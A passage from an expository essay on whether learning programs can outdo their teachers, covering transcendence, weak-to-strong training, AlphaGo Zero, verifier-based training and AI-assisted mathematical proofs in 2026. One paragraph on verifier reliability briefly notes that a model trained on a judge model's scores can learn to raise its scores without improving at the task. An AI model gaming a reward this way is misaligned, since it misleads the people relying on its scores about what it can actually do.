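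These men were presumably no less intelligent than the local people, though nobody measured either group's intelligence, and they had a strong motive to find food. Their failure suggests that individual reasoning is a poor substitute for knowledge that a community has built up. But these are selected cases and may not represent travellers in general. Franklin's men were ill and too numerous for the land to feed easily, whereas Inuit travelled in small groups. Local people also had relatives to help them, and they too went hungry in bad years. King benefited from both local knowledge and local hospitality, so his survival does not show how much each mattered.

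The cases are most useful as evidence against the idea that a clever person can quickly reconstruct what a culture knows. They do not show that the culture's members were better at unfamiliar problems, since an Inuit hunter would have had similar trouble making a living in Victorian London.

### Tools that carry part of the thinking

People also inherit tools that do part of their thinking. Most people can't easily multiply 47 by 38 in their heads, but on paper they can multiply 47 by 8 to get 376, then by 30 to get 1,410, and add the results to get 1,786. The paper holds the intermediate results, and the notation divides a hard problem into several easy steps. A calculator does those easy steps too. *Making Cognitive Niches Explicit* criticises theories of culture, including Osiurak and Reynaud's, for concentrating on what happens inside individual heads and so neglecting such external aids.

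The engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted to improve such aids systematically. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he treated a person as part of a system that also includes language, tools, methods and training. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and had people write with it. He suggested that people would have developed different habits of writing and thinking if every pencil had been that clumsy. His team later built a computer system with a mouse, linked documents and shared editing, which he demonstrated in San Francisco in 1968. He planned for the team to use each improvement to develop the next.

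Engelbart borrowed the idea of amplifying intelligence from Ashby, but he thought the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system, not to the machine. The 1968 demonstration was persuasive evidence that such a system lets people get more done, but it did not test whether they became better at solving unfamiliar problems.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some tools are literally part of a person's mind. They imagined Inga, who wants to visit a museum and remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in his notebook. They argued that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. Otto's notebook plays the role of Inga's memory, so in their view he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before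 he looks it up. They limited this claim to tools that a person uses much as Otto uses his notebook, which he consults constantly, can always get at and trusts.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a tool can affect someone's thinking without being part of it. Other critics point out that memory changes by itself as a person learns, whereas entries in a notebook stay the same until Otto rewrites them. Defenders answer that these differences do not matter if the notebook guides Otto's actions as memory guides Inga's. The two sides disagree about how similar two processes must be to count as the same kind. No experiment on what Otto can do would settle this, because both sides agree that he finds the museum.

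If Clark and Chalmers are right, a person who makes a better notebook may enlarge their own mind. This would improve the maker, but the notebook would not be more intelligent than its maker, since it can do nothing without Otto. A larger memory for addresses also may not make Otto more intelligent, just as learning to repeat long strings of digits does not.

### Capability and intelligence in a culture

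A society with its libraries, tools and specialists can clearly do far more than any of its members. Culture can also raise an individual's intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it. For example, someone who has learned algebra can solve equations that no teacher has shown them, in trade, engineering or astronomy. Henrich's claim that culture makes people smart is plausible for general methods like algebra, but much less so for a recipe that its users cannot adapt.

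These experiments show that people can improve a design past the point where they fully understand it. Nobody in them made anything more intelligent than its makers, since wheels and paper aeroplanes do not solve problems and a sorting method works only when someone carries it out. But if people were improving a problem-solver, incomplete understanding would not by itself prevent it from becoming better at solving problems than they are, as long as they could recognise the improvement.

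## Experiments in which programs outdo their teachers

Learning programs allow a more direct test than wheels and paper aeroplanes, because a program solves problems itself and researchers can control everything it learns from. Researchers have found that a program can surpass its teachers by cancelling out their errors, combining what different teachers know, or making its own attempts and learning from the ones that a verifier accepts.

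### Cancelling errors

Suppose three chess players each choose between two moves, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. A majority vote is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, more often than any one player. With 101 such players, the vote would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

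A program that imitates many players can take such a vote without anyone counting. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for a trained program's performing better than every one of the experts it imitates. Let f₁ to f_k be the experts, with f_i(y|x) the probability that expert i gives the output y for the input x, such as a move for a chess position. Let R(f) be the average reward that f earns. A program f̂ achieves transcendence if

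R(f̂) > max R(f_i)

where the maximum is over all the experts. Zhang and colleagues proved that plain imitation can never achieve this if every expert is equally likely to supply the example for any given input. The program that predicts such examples best is simply the average of the experts:

f̂(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)) / k

Playing this way amounts to copying a randomly chosen expert on each move. The program's average reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. A program that imitated the three players would be right 60 per cent of the time.

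The program can do better by always playing the move it has learned is most likely. If two of the three players favour the right move in some position, the plain imitator plays it two times in three, but a program that always chooses the most likely move plays it every time. A setting called temperature controls this. At temperature 1, the program picks moves in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues proved that if always choosing the most likely output beats the best expert, every sufficiently low temperature does too.

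A program trained by the same method can surpass even a single teacher, if the teacher's mistakes are random. Suppose a player has 20 legal moves, plays the best move half the time and otherwise picks any of the 20 at random. The player will then choose the best move with a probability of 52.5 per cent and each of the others with a probability of 2.5 per cent. A program that learns these probabilities and always plays the likeliest move will play perfectly. If the player makes the same mistake every time, the program will copy it.

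To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained separate networks on Lichess games between players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each network learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers did not give the networks the board, the rules or any information about how good the players were. They then had each network play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 networks both reached a rating of about 1500, but the 1500 network did not surpass the players it had learned from. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score roughly 95 per cent against them, so the 1000 network was far better than anyone whose games it had learned from.

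Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they make a serious mistake, and different players make different mistakes. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 network failed because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer individual errors to cancel. They found that the variety of moves in common positions did fall as the rating limit rose, but this evidence is weak because it comes from only three sets of players. The 1000 and 1300 networks finished at about the same level, which might instead mean that a network of this size could not play much better without being shown the board. The researchers also warn that cancelling errors is not evidence that a program can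 devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

### Combining what different teachers know

The proof about plain imitation assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply any example, but people write more about subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 50 per cent of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70 per cent. If each wrote half of the material on each subject, a plain imitator would also score 70 per cent. But if each writes 90 per cent of the material on their own subject, the imitator scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86 per cent, without any change in temperature.

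Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill selection*. They distinguish it from *skill denoising*, in which errors cancel out, and *skill generalisation*, in which a program combines knowledge from several experts to answer a question that none of them could. To study each separately, they took the structure of a real database of facts and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no network could already know the answers. They then trained networks on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about this invented world.

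In the denoising experiment, each expert had only 20 per cent of the facts right and random errors in place of the rest. A network trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave the most likely answer, but only about 20 per cent at temperature 1. Most of the experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the right answer was still usually the most common.

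People who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, so it is optimistic to assume that their errors are random. Abreu and colleagues therefore tested selection with experts who knew either 1 or 10 per cent of the facts and wrote more often about what they knew. With enough experts, the network's accuracy was nearly perfect. It was lower when the experts wrote more about subjects they did not know.

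Generalisation was much harder. One expert might know which company a woman works for, and another might know which city the company is in, but neither could say which city the woman's employer is in. After training on 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both facts, the network answered 34 per cent of the questions that required facts from different experts. Shortcuts that did not combine facts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, scored 20 per cent. The network had learned nearly all the separate facts, so it failed because it did not combine them. When the researchers let it write out the intermediate step, accuracy rose to more than 60 per cent. Naming the company splits the question into two simpler ones, each of which some expert could answer, so the network needs only selection.

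No expert could answer any of these questions, so even a score of 34 per cent is higher than any expert's. But the answers followed from facts the experts had already written down. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out *skill discovery*, in which a program would find an ability absent from its sources.

### Students that surpass a single teacher

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher. They took a model already trained on a large amount of text, trained it further using only the weak model's answers, and checked whether it did better than the weak model. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student at the level of GPT-4 recovered a substantial fraction of the gap between itself and a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

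Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model*, give the measure used for this, the *performance gap recovered*:

(teacher's error − student's error) / (teacher's error − student's error if it had learned from correct answers)

Suppose the teacher gets 40 per cent of questions wrong and the student would get 10 per cent wrong after learning from correct answers. If the student gets 25 per cent wrong after learning from the teacher, it has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

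This was important evidence that a teacher's mistakes do not set a limit on the student. But the student had probably gained most of the relevant ability from its earlier training on human text, and the weak teacher's answers may have mainly indicated which task to perform.

Other explanations besides earlier training are possible. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reviews several theoretical papers in which a student surpasses its teacher without such training. In these theories, the student learns the consistent patterns in the teacher's answers more readily than the scattered errors. It therefore ends up closer to the truth than the teacher, provided that training stops before it learns the errors too, or that something else keeps it from learning them. Wu and colleagues proved that a student can filter out errors in this way in linear regression,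 where a model predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of features.

A student may not need to be larger than its teacher to outdo it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* considers a student of the same size that learns by the same rule from a limited number of the teacher's answers. These answers do not determine the whole model, so the student cannot copy the teacher exactly, including its errors.

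The size of the gain depends on the kind of error. Some of a teacher's errors, called variance, come from the particular examples it learned from. Others, called bias, would remain on average whichever examples it had learned from. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that when variance dominates, a student can always make its error fall faster than the teacher's as data and model size grow. The student can reduce bias only under further conditions. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) identify a case in which the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. They also identify cases with a smaller gain and with none. All these results concern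 much simpler models than those that write text or computer code.

### When the advantage fades

Engineers more often use a large model to teach a smaller one, a practice called distillation, and here too the student sometimes outperforms its teacher. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Teacher's Footsteps*, divide a subject into the questions on which the student does better and those on which the teacher does. The student surpasses the teacher overall if it gains more on the first set than it loses on the second. This is little more than arithmetic, but it means that a teacher that corrects the student on every question may remove the student's advantage.

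*Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small student program outperformed its larger teacher at simulated household tasks, which the programs carried out by typing commands. The student made its own attempts, and training moved its choices towards the teacher's. In one experiment, the student's success rate started at 16.5 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for the teacher. It rose to 82.8 per cent, then fell to 73.7 per cent as training continued.

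Zhong and colleagues attribute this rise and fall to two effects that work at different speeds. Training repairs the student's weak choices, but it also erodes good choices that the teacher would not have made. When another student was learning to heat an apple, the probability that it would go to the microwave rose from less than 0.0001 to 0.87, but the probability that it would then give the correct command to heat the apple fell from 0.82 to 0.58, because the teacher rarely chose that command. The student still succeeded because the repair was much larger than the erosion.

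A simple model shows how this can put the student temporarily ahead. Suppose a task needs two correct decisions and the teacher makes each correctly 83 per cent of the time, so it succeeds in 0.83 × 0.83, or about 69 per cent, of attempts. The student starts out making one decision correctly 99 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, so it succeeds in 9.9 per cent of attempts. If training improves the weak decision much faster than it worsens the strong one, the student's success rate rises to about 82 per cent. With further training, both probabilities approach 83 per cent and the student's success rate falls back towards the teacher's 69 per cent.

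The researchers prevented most of the decline by leaving the student's choices alone wherever it had succeeded and the teacher disagreed. With this change, students finished up to 20 percentage points above their teachers. The method requires checking whether each attempt succeeded, which the teacher's preferences alone do not show.

A good teaching method does not guarantee that a student will outdo its teacher. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) limited the teacher's influence in another way. Their student with 8 billion weights achieved a higher average mathematics score than its teacher, which had 30 billion. A student with 1.7 billion weights improved from 25 to 53 per cent under the same teacher, but remained well below the teacher's 74 per cent.

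### How AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

If a verifier can tell whether an attempt succeeded, a program may not need a teacher at all. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), started it with random weights and gave it the rules of Go but no human games. It then repeated three steps:

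1. **Search.** For each position, the network gives a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who will win. The program uses these to explore 1,600 lines of play, favouring moves that look promising or that it has seldom tried. How often it explores each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does.
2. **Self-play.** The program chooses moves for both sides from π until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
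3. **Retraining.** An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.

The retraining step reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner, the sum measures how poorly the network predicts the moves that the search preferred, and the last term discourages very large weights, θ. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better moves to learn from. Samuel's checkers program had also learned by comparing quick judgements with more careful ones, but AlphaGo Zero was not restricted to features that a person had listed.

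After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master's training had included human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals.

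Silver and colleagues tested what human examples contributed by training another network of the same design on games between people. This network predicted human experts' moves more accurately than the self-taught program and played better at first, but the self-taught program defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. Imitating experts well and playing well are therefore different skills. Training for imitation rewards a network for predicting an expert's mistakes as well as their good moves.

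AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of moves that professionals had worked out over centuries, and later chose some previously unknown variations over the standard ones. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, a simple kind of chase across the board, but the program learned to handle them only late in training.

After training, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 when it could search ahead, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. Some of the program's superiority therefore came from examining many positions quickly. But the network also guided the search, and on its own it was nearly as strong as the complete program that beat the European champion in 2015.

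DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same method to master chess and shogi as well as Go. These games suit the method unusually well, because the rules score every finished game correctly and a program can lose millions of games with little harm. Even random play produces some wins and losses, so the program has something to learn from at the start.

### From games to mathematics and programming

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the formal language Lean, which makes Lean almost as good a verifier as the rules of Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm, and learns by searching for proofs that Lean accepts. According to Nature Asia (2025), its developers first converted mathematical statements into formal language automatically, which gave it 80 million to practise on. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal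 standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 points out of 42 at that year's Olympiad, a contest for school students, one point short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof started with a language model that had learned from human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from nothing. Most models that developers now train against a verifier also learned from human text first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verifiers such as a comparison with a known answer, which suits mathematics, and a set of tests that code has to pass.

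A common version of this training compares attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the algorithm calculates its *advantage*:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

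The same obstacle arose in *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where one program introduced faults into working software and another tried to repair them. In 63 sets of four attempts, the repairer failed every attempt in 47 and succeeded in every attempt in three, so almost 80 per cent of the sets were useless for comparing successes with failures. Liang and colleagues added a teacher whose successful repairs the student could study before it returned to trial and error. During training, the student's success rate on a standard test of real software faults rose from 27.7 to 31.7 per cent, still below the teacher's 38.5 per cent.

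After one round of training, the student also solved 20 of 688 fault-repair tasks that neither the teacher nor the untrained student had solved. In another experiment, a student that had solved 195 tasks improved to 208 after learning from a slightly weaker teacher, which solved 192. Some of the newly solved tasks may be due to chance, since the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The improvement with the weaker teacher is small, but it fits the distillation results, in which a student gains from a teacher that is better at only some tasks.

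### Whether training adds ability or brings it out

AlphaGo Zero's skill must have come from its training, since it began by playing at random. Training a language model by trial and error with a verifier may only bring out an ability the model already had. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100. If it makes 256 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 per cent. Training that raises its success rate to 50 per cent makes it far more reliable, but does not enable it to solve a problem it could never solve before.

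Researchers measure both *pass@1*, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and *pass@256*, the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models not trained against a verifier catch up with trained ones when both make many attempts. Cai and colleagues obtained a similar result for five models on three sets of mathematics problems, where ordinary training against a verifier lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average.

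They then tried to train the models to solve new problems. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved very rarely or never, gave it a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of them, and resumed training by trial and error. This raised pass@256 to 9.8 points above the untrained models' score. Training can thus enable models to solve new problems, although some of the new ideas presumably came from the teacher. Pass@256 is also an imperfect measure, since it counts correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Cai and colleagues cite more favourable results from studies that examined the reasoning or trained models for longer.

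Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which parts of a model's text account for the improvement that training brings. Training had raised a small model's score from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent on 120 problems from an American school mathematics competition. The researchers had the untrained model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice of word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained one usually did, recovered 35 per cent by itself.

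This suggests that the untrained model already had most of what it needed to write a good solution. But the few substitutions mattered, because each one affected everything the model wrote afterwards. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues used the untrained model's own first choice at the same kind of position, most of the additional benefit disappeared. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit either. Training had taught the model to make certain decisions well, and a solution can depend on a few such decisions.

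The evidence from these small models suggests that ordinary training against a verifier mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while outside guidance or longer training can extend them. Greater reliability is still a gain in intelligence if it carries over to unfamiliar problems, because a model that finds a solution once in 256 attempts, and cannot identify the correct one, has not usefully solved the problem.

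### How reliable a verifier has to be

A verifier that makes occasional mistakes may be good enough for easy problems but not for hard ones. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, about 95 per cent of the answers it accepts are correct. If the model is right only once in 100 attempts, as it might be on problems beyond its present ability, the verifier accepts about five wrong answers for every correct one. Training would then mostly reinforce mistakes.

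The rules of Go and a proof checker hardly ever make such mistakes. Software tests are less reliable, and Liang and colleagues warn that passing them does not guarantee that a repair is correct or secure. When no fixed rule can check a quality, such as the clarity of an explanation, developers often use another trained model as the judge. That model has usually learned from human judgements, so it may reproduce people's misconceptions, and a program trained on its scores can learn to earn higher scores without getting better at the task.

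## Machines compared with people in games, mathematics and research

The experiments on learning programs mostly used small models and problems whose answers the researchers already knew. Companies have also tested finished systems against world champions and skilled workers, and on problems that nobody had solved. These comparisons are less controlled, but the human competition is much stronger.

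### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, searching about 200 million chess positions a second. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. Nobody on either program's team played at Kasparov's or Lee's level, though IBM had hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to help prepare Deep Blue, and some of AlphaGo's builders were good amateurs.

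One short match is weak evidence of who is better. If two equal players meet five times, the chance that a given one wins at least four games is about 19 per cent. Deep Blue won its match by a single point. Later results removed the doubt: AlphaGo Master had an unbroken run of online wins, and chess programs that run on a phone are now stronger than any human champion.

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move was one that hardly any professional would have considered. DeepMind later reported that the program had estimated a one in 10,000 chance of a human choosing it. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but it was clearly doing more than reproducing them.

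After Deep Blue's victory, some people concluded that chess had never needed much intelligence. Mathematical research is a broader test because its problems vary greatly. Open problems also have no known solutions, so a machine cannot have learned the answers beforehand.

### Open problems solved before November 2026

Someone has to check that a problem is still open. In October 2025 OpenAI celebrated GPT-5's solutions to ten problems set by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the solutions were already in the literature, according to *L’ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026) in the Italian magazine Internazionale. The model had done a useful literature search, finding papers unknown to the person who kept the list of unsolved problems, but it had not discovered the solutions itself.

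In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points lie on a flat sheet. On a suitable square grid, the number of pairs grows barely faster than the number of points, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a new arrangement that does. Will Sawin of Princeton estimated the gain at about 1 per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and shortened it.

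The model had applied standard tools from algebraic number theory to a question in plane geometry. According to the mathematician Thomas Bloom, a person would have found the same solution only by spending serious time on the problem, working on the assumption that Erdős was wrong, thinking of translating his construction into number fields, and knowing a specialised theory about those fields. Bloom credited the AI with "superhuman levels of patience" as well as wide technical knowledge. The knowledge was in print, but few people met all the requirements at once. This was an important advance because the small networks of the previous section were poor at combining what separate experts knew.

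In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Waves can focus intensely, as light does under a magnifying glass. The conjecture is that the most extreme focusing lasts only briefly, so the wave is usually much less concentrated. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), a Chinese summary of OpenAI's announcement, the proof depends on a new auxiliary differential equation. People had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019.

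The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. A set of points that contains a needle pointing in every direction can have zero volume, but the conjecture is that such a set must have the full dimension of the space around it. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case in 2025. OpenAI's models produced their proof on 18 October, and OpenAI had a version in the proof-checking language Lean by the next day.

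Lean can establish that a theorem follows from accepted axioms, but people still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant and that any accompanying explanation matches the proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports on a proof OpenAI published in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI acknowledged that its models might have produced two distinct proofs.

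### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628. Mathematicians wanted to know how large such errors can become. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the question to the zeros of a certain function, called the zeta function, which are the inputs that make it equal 0. Some zeros are at the negative even numbers. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others are complex numbers whose real part is exactly ½. If so, then for any number x above 2,657, the estimate of the primes below x is wrong by less than

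√x · ln x / 8π

where ln is the natural logarithm. For one million this is about 550, so the actual error of 130 is well within the limit. The difficulty was to show that no zero anywhere breaks the rule.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day two organisations that develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that two independent tools had compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and that separate programs had then checked the proof. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to *An AI solves the Riemann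 hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026). Andrew Sutherland at MIT also repeated them, and one of his checks took more than 72 hours of computing.

Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. In a letter quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he set out to combine two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler problem, then identified the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude supplied many of the later steps. For example, it proposed making the length of a chain of transformations the square root of the quantity being studied, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he had a limited grasp of some of the mathematics in the proof, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

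The proof is therefore the joint work of a person and a machine. Three months earlier, a member of Anthropic's staff had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it raised the share of zeros known to obey the rule from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The earlier failure suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but the model may also have improved in the meantime. No one knows how far Alpöge would have got alone.

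The evidence on whether the ideas were original is mixed. OpenAI's models had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October, and mathematicians recognised many of the ideas in that proof. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that people had toyed with them but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. His first impression of the November proof was that it worked quite differently, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). But Alpöge says the November proof descends from an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem.

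### Linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture

Four days later OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in linear programming. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls them the two big open problems in optimisation. Linear programming is the task of finding the best plan when the goal and the limits are all simple sums. For example, a baker with limited flour and oven time might want to know how many loaves and cakes to make for the most profit. The baker's possible plans form a polygon, and one of its corners is always a best plan. With hundreds of products, the polygon becomes a polyhedron in hundreds of dimensions.

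Good methods for such problems have existed for decades, but in those known to be efficient in every case, the guaranteed number of arithmetic steps depended on how many digits the numbers had. OpenAI's models found a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of steps depends only on the number of quantities and limits and grows no faster than some fixed power of them. The mathematician Stephen Smale had listed this problem ninth among his problems for the twenty-first century.

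Their other result disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which was that a reasonably short path of edges joins any two corners of a polyhedron. Gil Kalai (2026) discusses the disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. Some polyhedra have corners so far apart that no fixed power of the polyhedron's size limits the distance. The simplex method, the most famous method of linear programming, moves from corner to corner along the edges. Any method that does so will sometimes take far too long from an unlucky starting corner, even by the shortest route. The disproof passed Lean's checker. According to therandomarchivist in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, OpenAI published it among nine papers, with formal versions of selected results.

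### How many problems the machines failed to solve

On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, which is roughly 6 per cent of all the problems attempted. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the 372, and OpenAI withdrew three results within days. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

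The 6 per cent success rate was on problems where people had failed or made only partial progress. No mathematician could plausibly have solved over 200 of them, in so many fields, in any amount of time. The low rate still matters because machines may be solving only the problems that suit them. This doubt applies less to the Riemann hypothesis because, as thezvi points out, people had named it in advance as the mathematical result that would signal very powerful AI.

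The AI-assisted proof came sooner than forecasters had expected. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, had recently speculated that such a proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The article also raises the possibility that the ability needed for such a proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

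### Choosing experiments and finishing long tasks

Research also requires deciding what is worth trying. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* with eight open-ended AI research tasks. Contestants designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding program ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill gave no advantage. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task from a pool of 24 recruited experts. By this measure, models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

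METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on many tasks, most of them in software, and estimates how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR puts the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025. The horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, which would increase it tenfold in a year.

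A 27-hour horizon means that the model fails half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours, though the model may finish much sooner. METR's figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, where a model can often test its own work. METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but it had no equally simple measure for these.

The research group Epoch AI reported much less favourable results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two had roughly tied on an index combining many standard tests. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and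 struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The models did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

An earlier experiment had found similar weaknesses. Researchers gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The researchers who wrote those papers scored the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6, as R&D World reports in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program*. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and had trouble abandoning approaches that weren't working. The experimenters published this in July 2026, so it is weak evidence about the models of November.

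These findings conflict less than they seem to. In *TasteVal*, a contestant learns from each experiment how well an idea has worked, and on METR's tasks a program or a known answer can show whether the work is right. Epoch's employees, however, have to judge for themselves whether a report is good enough. Models have improved fastest where work can be checked in these ways, partly because developers can use the checks to train them. The human standard also differs, since Epoch's employees were doing work they were hired to do, on subjects they knew well.

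Paid freelance work also lacks an automatic verifier. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects, each with the client's instructions and the work the client accepted from a freelancer. According to El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, Claude Fable 5.2 met the required standard on 99 of them in November, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 51. The comparison favours people because it includes only projects that a freelancer completed successfully. A different freelancer would presumably fail at some of them too.

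### Whether solving problems is the aim of mathematics

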